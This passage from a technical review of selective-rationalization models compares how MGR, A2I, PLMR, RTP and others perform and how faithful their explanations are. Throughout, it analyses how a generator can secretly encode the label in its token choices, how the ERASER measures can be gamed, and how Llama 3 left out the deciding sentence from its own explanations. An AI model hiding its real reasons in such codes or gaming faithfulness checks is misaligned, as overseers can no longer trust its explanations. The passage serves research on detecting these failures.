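Training the predictor on random selections does not remove every kind of encoding. Puli and colleagues built images with a colour on the left and two animal pictures on the right. The colour determined whether the upper or the lower animal set the label. When REAL-X could select only one part of the image, it always chose the relevant animal and left out the colour. The selected picture was informative, but the explanation did not show why that picture, rather than the other, determined the label.

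EVAL-X gives such explanations too much credit. In a simulated version of the task, one that left out the deciding feature scored about −0.4, while a constant selection, which cannot encode anything, scored about −0.6. These scores are average log-probabilities of the correct label, so higher is better. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α·φ

Here φ is the average mutual information between E_v and the label given the selected words, and α is 20 in the experiments. If there are two equally common labels and the estimates are accurate, an explanation that scores below −0.69 must be encoding.

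In a simple example of the comma code, every review contains the comma and "citrus smell" in the same places, half the reviews are positive, and the generator includes the comma in the rationales for 95% of the positive reviews and 5% of the negative ones. An evaluator can't predict the label from the words alone, so EVAL-X is −0.69. The choice of tokens gives 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49 nats of information about the label, and STRIPE-X is about −10.6.

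Puli and colleagues also applied the test to explanations written by the language model Llama 3. Each text described a day with one adjective and a film with another, and some texts ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. Llama 3 had to judge the sentiment about the film and list all the words that its selection depended on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The score was −2.78. An explanation can therefore leave out part of the reasoning even if every word in it is relevant.

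### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

In the MGR paper, Liu and colleagues report accuracy, rationale length and agreement with human markings, but no measure of faithfulness. Two measures from the ERASER benchmark might seem an obvious choice. For a classifier m, a text x, a rationale r and the predicted label j, DeYoung and colleagues define

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

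where x∖r is the text without the rationale. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the label's probability when the rationale is missing. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale remains. As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains, a faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Suppose an ordinary classifier gives the full beer review a 0.90 probability of being positive, "fresh citrus smell" alone 0.85, and the rest of the review 0.60. Sufficiency is then 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the phrase alone is almost enough for the prediction. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, so removing the phrase lowers the probability considerably.

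The measures are much harder to interpret for RNP or MGR, because the predictor has never received a full text in training. Its output for one may be arbitrary. Using the model's actual prediction as m(x) avoids this problem, but the actual prediction already comes from the rationale alone, so sufficiency is always exactly 0. Comprehensiveness still requires the predictor to classify the rest of the text, which is unlike anything it has learned from. The following invented figures show how this can reward a code:

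| Rationale | Probability from the rationale | Probability from the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, "citrus", "smell" (code) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 |
| "Lovely fresh citrus smell" (no code) | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the rest of the review has no comma, so the predictor classifies it as negative. In the second row, the rest still contains "crisp and bright", so an honest predictor responds to its positive tone. The code scores better even though it hides the reason.

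Training a new predictor on the texts without their rationales, as the ROAR method does, would make these inputs familiar. But Puli and colleagues prove that an encoding explanation can get the best possible ROAR score. In their images, the selection that left out the deciding colour got the same score as the one that included it.

Even for ordinary classifiers, the ERASER measures are easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that checks whether an input is a full text or an altered one and adjusts the classifier's output to match. On the medical trial reports, it raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the classifier's F1 of 58.2 on the task. DeYoung and colleagues presented the measures only as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question.

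### Can several generators share a code?

The best argument that MGR should produce more faithful rationales than RNP is that the generators' accidental preferences may cancel early in training, which makes it harder for a code to develop. But they may not cancel. There are 4,845 ways to select four tokens from the 20 in the beer review, so the generators could use different codes that do not conflict. All three could also learn the same code from the shared predictor. They may then produce the same masks, so matching masks at the end of training are not evidence that the code is gone.

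MGR's better F1 scores are indirect evidence that its explanations are more faithful. A generator that selects the real reasons gives the predictor something better to learn from, so the predictor gains less from a code that signals the label. But the scores don't rule out such a code. On beer appearance in the decorrelated data, MGR selects about 23 tokens from an average test review of 126, and roughly four of them are outside the sentences that people marked. A single token is enough to signal one of two labels, whether it is inside or outside a marked sentence.

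Discarding the other generators after training removes part of the explanation for the predictor's behaviour, because the predictor learned from all three, though it does not weaken the exclusion guarantee. If a discarded generator used "thin head" as a signal for a good smell, the predictor may still respond to this phrase when the remaining generator selects it. The rationale would correctly show which words the predictor received, but someone who examined only the remaining generator's selections could not discover where this response came from.

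If the generators still select different phrases after training, each phrase faithfully explains the prediction made from it. Users see only the phrase from the generator that Liu and colleagues chose to keep, and cannot tell that another would have worked equally well. Keeping the discarded generators for testing only would show how often this happens.

### Attacking the predictor

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues use a second generator for a very different purpose. Their method, A2I (short for "Attack to Inspection and Instruction"), trains an attacker to select words that make the predictor give the wrong label. With two labels coded as 0 and 1, the attacker f_A minimises

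H(1 − Y, f_P(f_A(X)))

where H is the cross-entropy. From a negative beer review, the attacker thus looks for words that the predictor will take as positive. If the predictor relies on the comma code, this is easy, because negative reviews contain commas too. A phrase such as "lovely fresh citrus smell" is much harder to find in a negative review. A successful attack therefore suggests that the predictor relies on something that does not distinguish the two kinds of review.

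The predictor then receives the attacker's selection Z_A with the instruction to treat it as uninformative. In addition to the usual loss, it minimises

H([0.5, 0.5], f_P(Z_A))

If the predictor gives the attacker's comma a 0.95 probability of being positive, this term is −½ ln 0.95 − ½ ln 0.05 = 1.52. Its minimum is 0.69, when that probability is 0.5. The attacker's parameters stay fixed during this step. The attacker then trains while the generator and predictor stay fixed, and the two steps alternate.

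The attacker may also find genuine praise in a negative review, for instance from someone who liked one thing about the smell but disliked it overall. Liu and colleagues calculate the effect for a phrase that occurs in a share p₁ of positive reviews and p₀ of negative ones. If the generator selects it whenever it occurs in a positive review and the attacker does the same in negative reviews, the predictor settles on a probability of

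1 − p₀ / (2p₁ + 2p₀)

With p₁ at 0.80 and p₀ at 0.05, this probability is 0.97, so the instruction does little harm to a good rationale. The probability is at least 0.75 as long as the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

The same formula shows that the instruction weakens an established code but does not eliminate it. A comma that occurs in every review has p₁ = p₀ = 1, so if the generator keeps selecting it only from positive reviews, the predictor settles on 0.75, not 0.5. But the comma now gives a loss of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for the phrase, so the generator can reduce its loss by switching to the phrase. Whether it switches depends on training, since the predictor must first learn to recognise such phrases.

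### What the attacks achieved

Liu and colleagues added A2I to RNP and tested it on decorrelated BeerAdvocate. The table gives F1 before and after:

| Sparsity | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 48.8 → 57.8 | 63.7 → 66.6 | 58.7 → 62.0 |
| About 20% | 72.1 → 76.2 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 58.8 → 59.7 |
| About 30% | 65.7 → 73.3 | 52.0 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 43.7 |

Adding A2I to RNP raised F1 in all nine settings, by 4.4 points on average and by 9.0 at most. Differences in how much text the models selected account for some of this gain. On aroma at the highest setting, RNP selected 30.7% of the text and the version with A2I selected 27.8%, which is closer to the 15.6% that people marked. This difference alone could explain more than half of the 5.0-point gain in that setting. A2I also improved FR in all nine settings, by up to 6.9 points, so it adds something that FR's shared encoder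 does not provide.

On the hotel reviews, F1 rose by 4.6 points for location, 13.6 for service and 4.8 for cleanliness, but the RNP scores used for comparison came from an earlier paper. All the text results come from single runs with the same seed. Liu and colleagues repeated their graph experiments, however, with five seeds. In these experiments, the rationale is part of a network diagram. On one graph dataset, F1 rose from 36.4 to 40.0, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.5, so individual runs overlapped considerably.

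These scores again measure plausibility. The attack success rate, the share of reviews for which the attacker obtains the wrong label, is a more direct test for hidden codes. The rate was very high against ordinary RNP, and the instruction reduced it to about 50% on all three beer aspects. A rate near 50% is expected if the attacker found only neutral words and the predictor had to guess.

The low rate may mean that the predictor stopped relying on uninformative words, or that it learned to resist the one attacker it trained with. A new attacker, trained after the predictor is fixed, might still find a weakness. A high rate is ambiguous too, because it can come from a spurious correlation rather than a hidden code. For example, if the predictor relies on a beer's taste when the label concerns its smell, an attacker can succeed with genuine praise of the taste.

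### A proposed test for multi-generator models

The proposal below gives more detail on the earlier idea of attacking MGR's predictor. Neither the MGR paper nor the A2I paper tests this proposal.

Researchers would train models with one generator and models with three, using the same predictor learning rate for both, and then freeze all the networks. They would then train several new attackers against each frozen predictor. The attackers would have the same target length as the generators but no penalty for selecting scattered words, since a code may use isolated tokens. Fewer successful attacks on the three-generator predictor would be evidence for MGR.

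The hotel reviews suit this test better than the beer reviews because their labels are balanced and a rate of 50% has a clear meaning. The attacks need labels but no human markings, so researchers could use all 1,812 development reviews for location instead of the 200 marked ones. This would reduce the standard error of a rate near 50% from 3.5 to 1.2 percentage points. People could then read the successful selections without the rest of the review. If they can't tell what the reviewer thought of the location but the predictor confidently gives the wrong label, a code is likely. If they see praise for the breakfast, the problem is a spurious correlation.

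An evaluator like EVAL-X could check the rationales from all three generators, including the two that MGR normally discards. If its accuracy were far below the predictor's for only one generator, that generator would probably have its own code. A similar gap for all three would point to a shared code, which agreement between their masks could not reveal.

The evaluator would need different training from the evaluator for digits. Keeping each token with a probability of one half leaves about 70 tokens of a 140-token review, and almost never as few as the 14 to 28 in a typical rationale. The evaluator might therefore do badly on rationales simply because they are short. Training it on random selections of widely varying length, including whole phrases, should reduce this problem. Testing it on human-marked phrases would provide a check. If it also fails on those, its low accuracy on MGR's rationales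 is not evidence of a code.

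## What does the method cost, and does it work with pretrained language models?

MGR needs more computing resources than RNP only during training. With three generators, it trains four networks instead of RNP's two, but the finished model runs one generator and one predictor, as RNP does.

For each training text, RNP runs its generator once and its predictor once. With three generators, MGR makes six runs, because its predictor classifies each generator's rationale separately. With n generators, MGR has n + 1 networks but makes 2n runs, so a training step takes roughly n times as much computation as in RNP. A graphics card can do many of these runs in parallel, so training time may grow more slowly. Liu and colleagues trained all their models on a single type of consumer card, the RTX 3090. They call the computation needed for training MGR's major limitation.

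### Sharing one encoder

To reduce the cost, Liu and colleagues tried a version in which the generators share one GRU and each has only its own final linear layer. This version has about as many parameters as RNP. It saves less computation, because the predictor still has to classify three rationales, so four of the six runs remain. The table gives F1 on correlated BeerAdvocate, from single runs:

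| Sparsity | Aspect | Inter-RAT | MGR, shared GRU | MGR, separate GRUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | Appearance | 54.6 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| | Aroma | 51.1 | 52.0 | 62.8 |
| | Palate | 40.2 | 53.6 | 61.1 |
| About 20% | Appearance | 68.6 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| | Aroma | 52.8 | 71.1 | 71.9 |
| | Palate | 36.4 | 49.9 | 57.3 |
| About 30% | Appearance | 60.8 | 68.4 | 71.1 |
| | Aroma | 49.6 | 50.0 | 60.1 |
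| | Palate | 32.8 | 33.1 | 38.7 |

At 20% sparsity, sharing lowers the score by less than a point on appearance and aroma, but by 7.4 points on palate. The losses are mostly larger at the other sparsity levels, and the appearance score falls drastically at 10%.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the collapse. People marked about 18% of the text for this aspect, so a 10% selection makes the right words hard to find, and a shared encoder limits how widely the generators can explore. The first reason cannot explain much on its own, because the full model had the same 10% limit and reached 65.0. The second is more plausible, because all three generators choose words from the same features and every update to the shared GRU changes all of them. If the GRU learns to recognise the wrong sentences, no generator can easily select anything else for the predictor. The collapse could also be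 due to an unlucky run.

Liu and colleagues point out that the shared-encoder version still beats Inter-RAT in most settings. The group's own 2024 runs of RNP are a stronger baseline, with an average F1 of 55.8 over the same nine settings, compared with 53.7 for the shared-encoder version. Without the collapsed setting, it leads RNP by 57.2 to 55.3, so sharing the encoder removes most of MGR's advantage.

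### Why BERT can make rationales worse

All the results for MGR so far come from small recurrent networks. A GRU of the size Liu and colleagues used has fewer than 400,000 parameters, not counting the word vectors. The base version of BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, has 110 million parameters and 12 transformer layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens. Models like BERT usually classify text better than GRUs, so one might expect them to select better rationales too.

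Liu and colleagues left BERT out partly because the models they compared with did not use it, and partly because of results in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen et al., 2022). With BERT, two descendants of RNP, VIB and SPECTRA, reached F1 scores of only 20.5 and 28.6 on beer appearance, and 23.5 and 19.5 on hotel cleanliness.

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found the same pattern on short reviews of beer aroma. The table gives F1 for three models with different encoders:

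| Encoder | RNP | INVRAT | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, one layer | 41.8 | 44.1 | 50.2 |
| GRU, three layers | 44.9 | 45.0 | 53.7 |
| BERT | 32.0 | 33.2 | 39.5 |

A larger GRU helps a little, but BERT lowers every score by about 10 points or more. Yuan and colleagues ran the GRU models themselves but copied the BERT scores from the paper on CR, a 2023 method for finding causally relevant words. Differences in tuning could therefore explain part of the gap.

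The problem does not show up in accuracy. On beer appearance, RNP with BERT predicted 91.5% of the labels correctly, but the words it selected had an F1 of only 25.2. Yuan and colleagues also found that in 30.7% of the aroma reviews, it predicted the right label from a selection that matched at most 20% of the marked words and consisted of at least 40% punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions. The 40% threshold is not very strict, because such tokens make up a large part of any English text. With a threshold of 50%, the share of reviews falls to 12.4%.

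Yuan and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to what they call token homogeneity. By BERT's last layer, they argue, the tokens' vectors have become so similar that the generator can hardly tell relevant words from irrelevant ones. They measured how far the vectors in a text spread around their average:

tr(Σ) = 1/(n − 1) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (hᵢⱼ − h̄ⱼ)²

Here hᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the vector of token i, h̄ⱼ is the average of that number over all n tokens, and tr(Σ) is the trace of the covariance matrix. Two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a spread of 1, while (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) have a spread of 0.01. On the hotel reviews, BERT and two similar models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, had a much smaller spread in the last layer than in the others.

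A weakness of this measure is that it also depends on the length of the vectors. If the last layer made every vector ten times shorter, the spread would fall by a factor of 100, although the relative differences between tokens would stay the same. The attention weights, which determine how much information each token receives from every other token, are better evidence. In BERT's last layers, they were almost the same for all the tokens in a text.

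The earlier findings on degeneration suggest another explanation, which Yuan and colleagues do not test. If every token's vector contains information about the whole review, the generator can infer the label from any token, even a full stop. It could then more easily encode the label in its selection of tokens, whether or not their vectors are similar.

### Splitting one model in two

Yuan and colleagues propose PLMR, which splits one pretrained model into a generator and a predictor. In BERT-base, the first seven layers form the generator and the last five form the predictor. The generator therefore selects words using vectors from the middle layers, which still differ more from one another than those in later layers. PLMR needs about half as many parameters as RNP with two copies of BERT.

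The sixth and seventh layers gradually prune the text. Each computes a mask and multiplies it by the previous mask, so a token dropped in the sixth layer cannot return in the seventh. For a final target of 10%, the two layers might keep 55% and then 10% of the tokens. Gradual pruning limits how much irrelevant words can mix with relevant ones.

During training, the predictor also classifies the full text. If L_r is the loss from the rationale, L_x the loss from the full text and L_s the penalty on the masks, PLMR minimises

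L_r + L_x + λ·h(L_r − L_x) + L_s

where h is an increasing function. The third term is meant to make the rationale at least as useful as the full text. But with h(x) = x, one of the forms that Yuan and colleagues suggest, and λ = 1, the value in their main experiments, the first three terms add up to 2L_r. The full-text loss then cancels out. Another choice of h would avoid this exact cancellation.

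The next table compares models that use BERT at about 10% sparsity, on beer reviews of at most 120 tokens. All scores except PLMR's come from the CR paper:

| Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| FR | 31.8 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| CR | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

PLMR's lead is large but somewhat overstated. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of its overall precision and recall, while the copied scores are lower than that calculation would give. Calculating RNP's F1 this way raises it to 26.9, 36.2 and 34.4, and reduces PLMR's lead on palate from 20.5 to 15.8 points. The baseline is also uncertain, because Liu and colleagues' A2I paper gives 20.0, 27.6 and 22.8 for RNP with BERT and cites the same CR paper.

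Without the two full-text terms, PLMR's F1 fell by only 1.8 to 4.5 points, so most of the improvement comes from the split and the pruning. A larger pretrained model did not help much. On the appearance aspect at about 20% sparsity, the base and large versions of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa all scored between 87.5 and 89.3. On the full-length correlated reviews, PLMR with BERT-base scored higher than MGR in seven of nine settings.

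BERT can also work better without being split. Liu and colleagues' N2R keeps RNP's two separate networks and changes only the generator's training objective. With BERT at about 10% sparsity, N2R reached an F1 of 49.9 on appearance and 57.6 on aroma, averaged over five seeds, so similar token vectors cannot be the only obstacle.

PLMR's rationales may also be unfaithful, depending on what the predictor receives. In their equations, Yuan and colleagues apply the mask to the original words, but the predictor consists of layers that normally receive vectors from the layer below. If it receives the seventh-layer vectors of the selected tokens, those vectors already contain information from unselected words, so the mask no longer guarantees that the prediction depends only on the rationale. One could test this by changing an unselected word while keeping the mask fixed. If the prediction changes,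 the predictor is using information from outside the rationale.

### Could several generators work with BERT?

The BERT comparisons in the papers on PLMR, N2R and A2I do not include MGR, so they provide no direct evidence of whether it works with pretrained language models. The memory requirement would be manageable. Three generators and a predictor based on BERT-base have about 440 million parameters. Training them with Adam in standard 32-bit precision takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 7 gigabytes in total, before counting the memory for processing the texts. An RTX 3090 has 24 gigabytes.

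A more serious difficulty is that MGR relies on its generators having different random starting values. Copies of BERT start from the same pretrained values, and only their new final layers differ. The generators would begin much like those in the shared-encoder version, although their encoders could drift apart during training. Starting from different pretrained models, such as BERT and ELECTRA, could restore some variety if the models divide texts into the same tokens.

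MGR's learning rates may also need adjusting. PLMR trains its transformer layers at a rate of 0.000005, a twentieth of the 0.0001 that Liu and colleagues used for GRUs in several related papers. Training a third generator at three times the first one's rate could be riskier with a pretrained model, because large updates can overwrite what it learned in pretraining.

### Training the classifier on full texts

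Another approach avoids training the predictor on rationales. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, train a single transformer, called RTP, to classify the full text and score every token for each possible label. The scores, between 0 and 1, form a mask m. For the correct label, RTP creates two altered versions of the text:

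x⁺ = m·x + (1 − m)·b

x⁻ = (1 − m)·x + m·b

Here x stands for the word vectors and b for an uninformative filler. A token with a score of 0.8 contributes 80% of its vector to x⁺ and 20% to x⁻. The same model classifies both versions. Training adjusts the scores so that x⁺ leads to the correct label and x⁻ does not, but it does not adjust the classifier to do better on these altered texts. Because the mask involves no random draw, the training signal passes directly through it.

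Brinner and Zarrieß compared RTP with transformer versions of older methods on film reviews and on scientific abstracts about invasive species. They let each method select as many tokens as people had marked, which removes the effect of length on F1. The last two columns give comprehensiveness, where higher is better:

| Method | F1, films | F1, abstracts | Comprehensiveness, films | Comprehensiveness, abstracts |
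|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 50.8 | 27.0 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| With complement predictor | 46.5 | 28.6 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| A2R | 48.6 | 26.4 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| RTP | 54.4 | 41.6 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

RTP's advantage in F1 is much greater on the abstracts. Some abstracts belong to several classes, so it helps that RTP can select different words for each class. The comprehensiveness scores favour RTP partly because its training directly penalises leaving useful evidence in x⁻. Brinner and Zarrieß also used agreement with human markings on the validation data to decide which version of a model to keep, whereas MGR used only prediction accuracy.

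Brinner and Zarrieß cite MGR as a remedy for interlocking but do not test it. RTP needs such a remedy less, because its classifier learns from full texts and cannot come to depend on one generator's selections. However, RTP lacks the exclusion guarantee, since every word can influence the prediction directly. Training it also takes more computation than training an ordinary classifier, because it requires a second pass through the model and more epochs.

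### Learning from a stronger model

Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, keep the separate generator and predictor but train them with help from a larger rationale model. In their method, REKD, a small student learns from the labels and also imitates the teacher's selections and predictions:

L = α·L_RE + (1 − α)·[λ_R Σₜ D_KL(Sₜᵀ ‖ Sₜˢ) + τ²·D_KL(Ŷᵀ ‖ Ŷˢ)]

L_RE is the student's usual loss, including the length penalty. Sₜ contains the probabilities of keeping and dropping token t, Ŷ contains the predicted label probabilities, and the superscripts T and S stand for teacher and student. If the teacher keeps "citrus" with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.5, this token adds 0.37 to the sum. The temperature τ falls from 5 to 0.1, so the probabilities are soft at first and sharper later. The student can therefore learn roughly which tokens matter before copying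 the exact selection towards the end.

Dai and Goebel tested REKD on film reviews, with about 10% of the tokens selected, and on pictures from CIFAR-10, with about 15% of the image patches selected. The table gives the students' accuracy, averaged over ten seeds:

| Student | Full input | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, films | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
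| BERT-mini, films | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| ViT-small, pictures | 98.1% | 88.9% | 96.8% |
| ViT-tiny, pictures | 96.8% | 79.7% | 93.6% |

In further tests on the pictures, ViT-tiny reached 93.0% with only the teacher's selections, almost the full result, but fell to 65% with only the teacher's predictions. When the teacher was another rationale model of the student's own size, accuracy rose only from 79.7% to 82%. The quality of the teacher's selections therefore mattered much more than having a second model to imitate.

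This raises a doubt about MGR, whose generators are all the same size and start untrained, so none can guide the others from the beginning. The comparison is indirect, because MGR's generators learn through a shared predictor and do not imitate one another. Several models could also be trained as candidates for a single teacher, as Dai and Goebel did when they trained ten teachers for each task and used one of them for all the students.

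Dai and Goebel deliberately measure accuracy rather than agreement with human markings. They give the example of a model that predicts cancer from the name of a hospital in a radiology report. The name would be a poor medical reason, but it would be a faithful rationale and would show users that the training data is biased. This is a good argument against using human markings to test faithfulness, but high accuracy can also come from a hidden code. If the teacher encodes labels in its selections, a student that copies them may learn the code too. Dai and Goebel acknowledge this risk and expect a validated teacher to reduce it, but they do not test for such codes.

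### Comparison with a large language model

In the N2R paper, Liu and colleagues also compared their model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They asked Llama to give a label and copy out the words that supported it. One version received two worked examples, and the other also trained on the class labels. N2R used small GRUs. The table gives F1 against the human markings:

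| Model | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2R | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama, trained on labels | 60.2 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 |
| Llama, two examples | 15.7 | 20.6 | 48.3 | 41.1 |

N2R's lead over Llama on the beer reviews is partly due to the length of the selections, which Liu and colleagues did not limit for Llama. The trained version of Llama had higher precision than N2R on all four datasets but copied out fewer words. On appearance, its precision and recall imply that it selected about 10% of the text, compared with 15% for N2R. The highest possible F1 is about 70 at Llama's length and 89 at N2R's.

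Llama-3.1-8B was already a small language model in 2025, and far stronger ones have appeared since. The comparison therefore shows that a small rationale model could compete with this one language model, not that language models in general are poor at this task. Liu and colleagues also suggest using small rationale models to remove irrelevant or biased passages from texts before a large model trains on them. They do not test this, and a biased generator could remove the wrong passages.

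Llama's copied words also differ from a rationale in MGR because Llama can use the whole review to choose its label. In the format that Liu and colleagues used, Llama writes the label before the supporting words. It generates text from left to right, so those words cannot have influenced the label. Asking for the explanation first, as in chain-of-thought prompting, allows the written reasoning to affect the answer, but the model can still use words in the review that its explanation never mentions.

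In self-consistency, a language model writes several chains of reasoning for the same question, and the most common final answer is chosen. Rationale-augmented ensembles extend the idea, for example by also varying the explanations in the prompt. Both resemble MGR in using several explanations, but they combine answers when the model is in use, so taking twenty samples means generating twenty answers to every new question. MGR needs its extra generators only during training.

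The vote also selects an answer, not an explanation. Suppose 14 of 20 samples call the smell of a beer good, eight because of "lovely fresh citrus smell" and six because of "crisp and bright". The majority supports the positive label but doesn't show which phrase the model relied on. The samples may also share biases, since they all come from the same model. However, written reasoning can express things that selected words cannot, such as why a "comfortable" room suggests a clean one.
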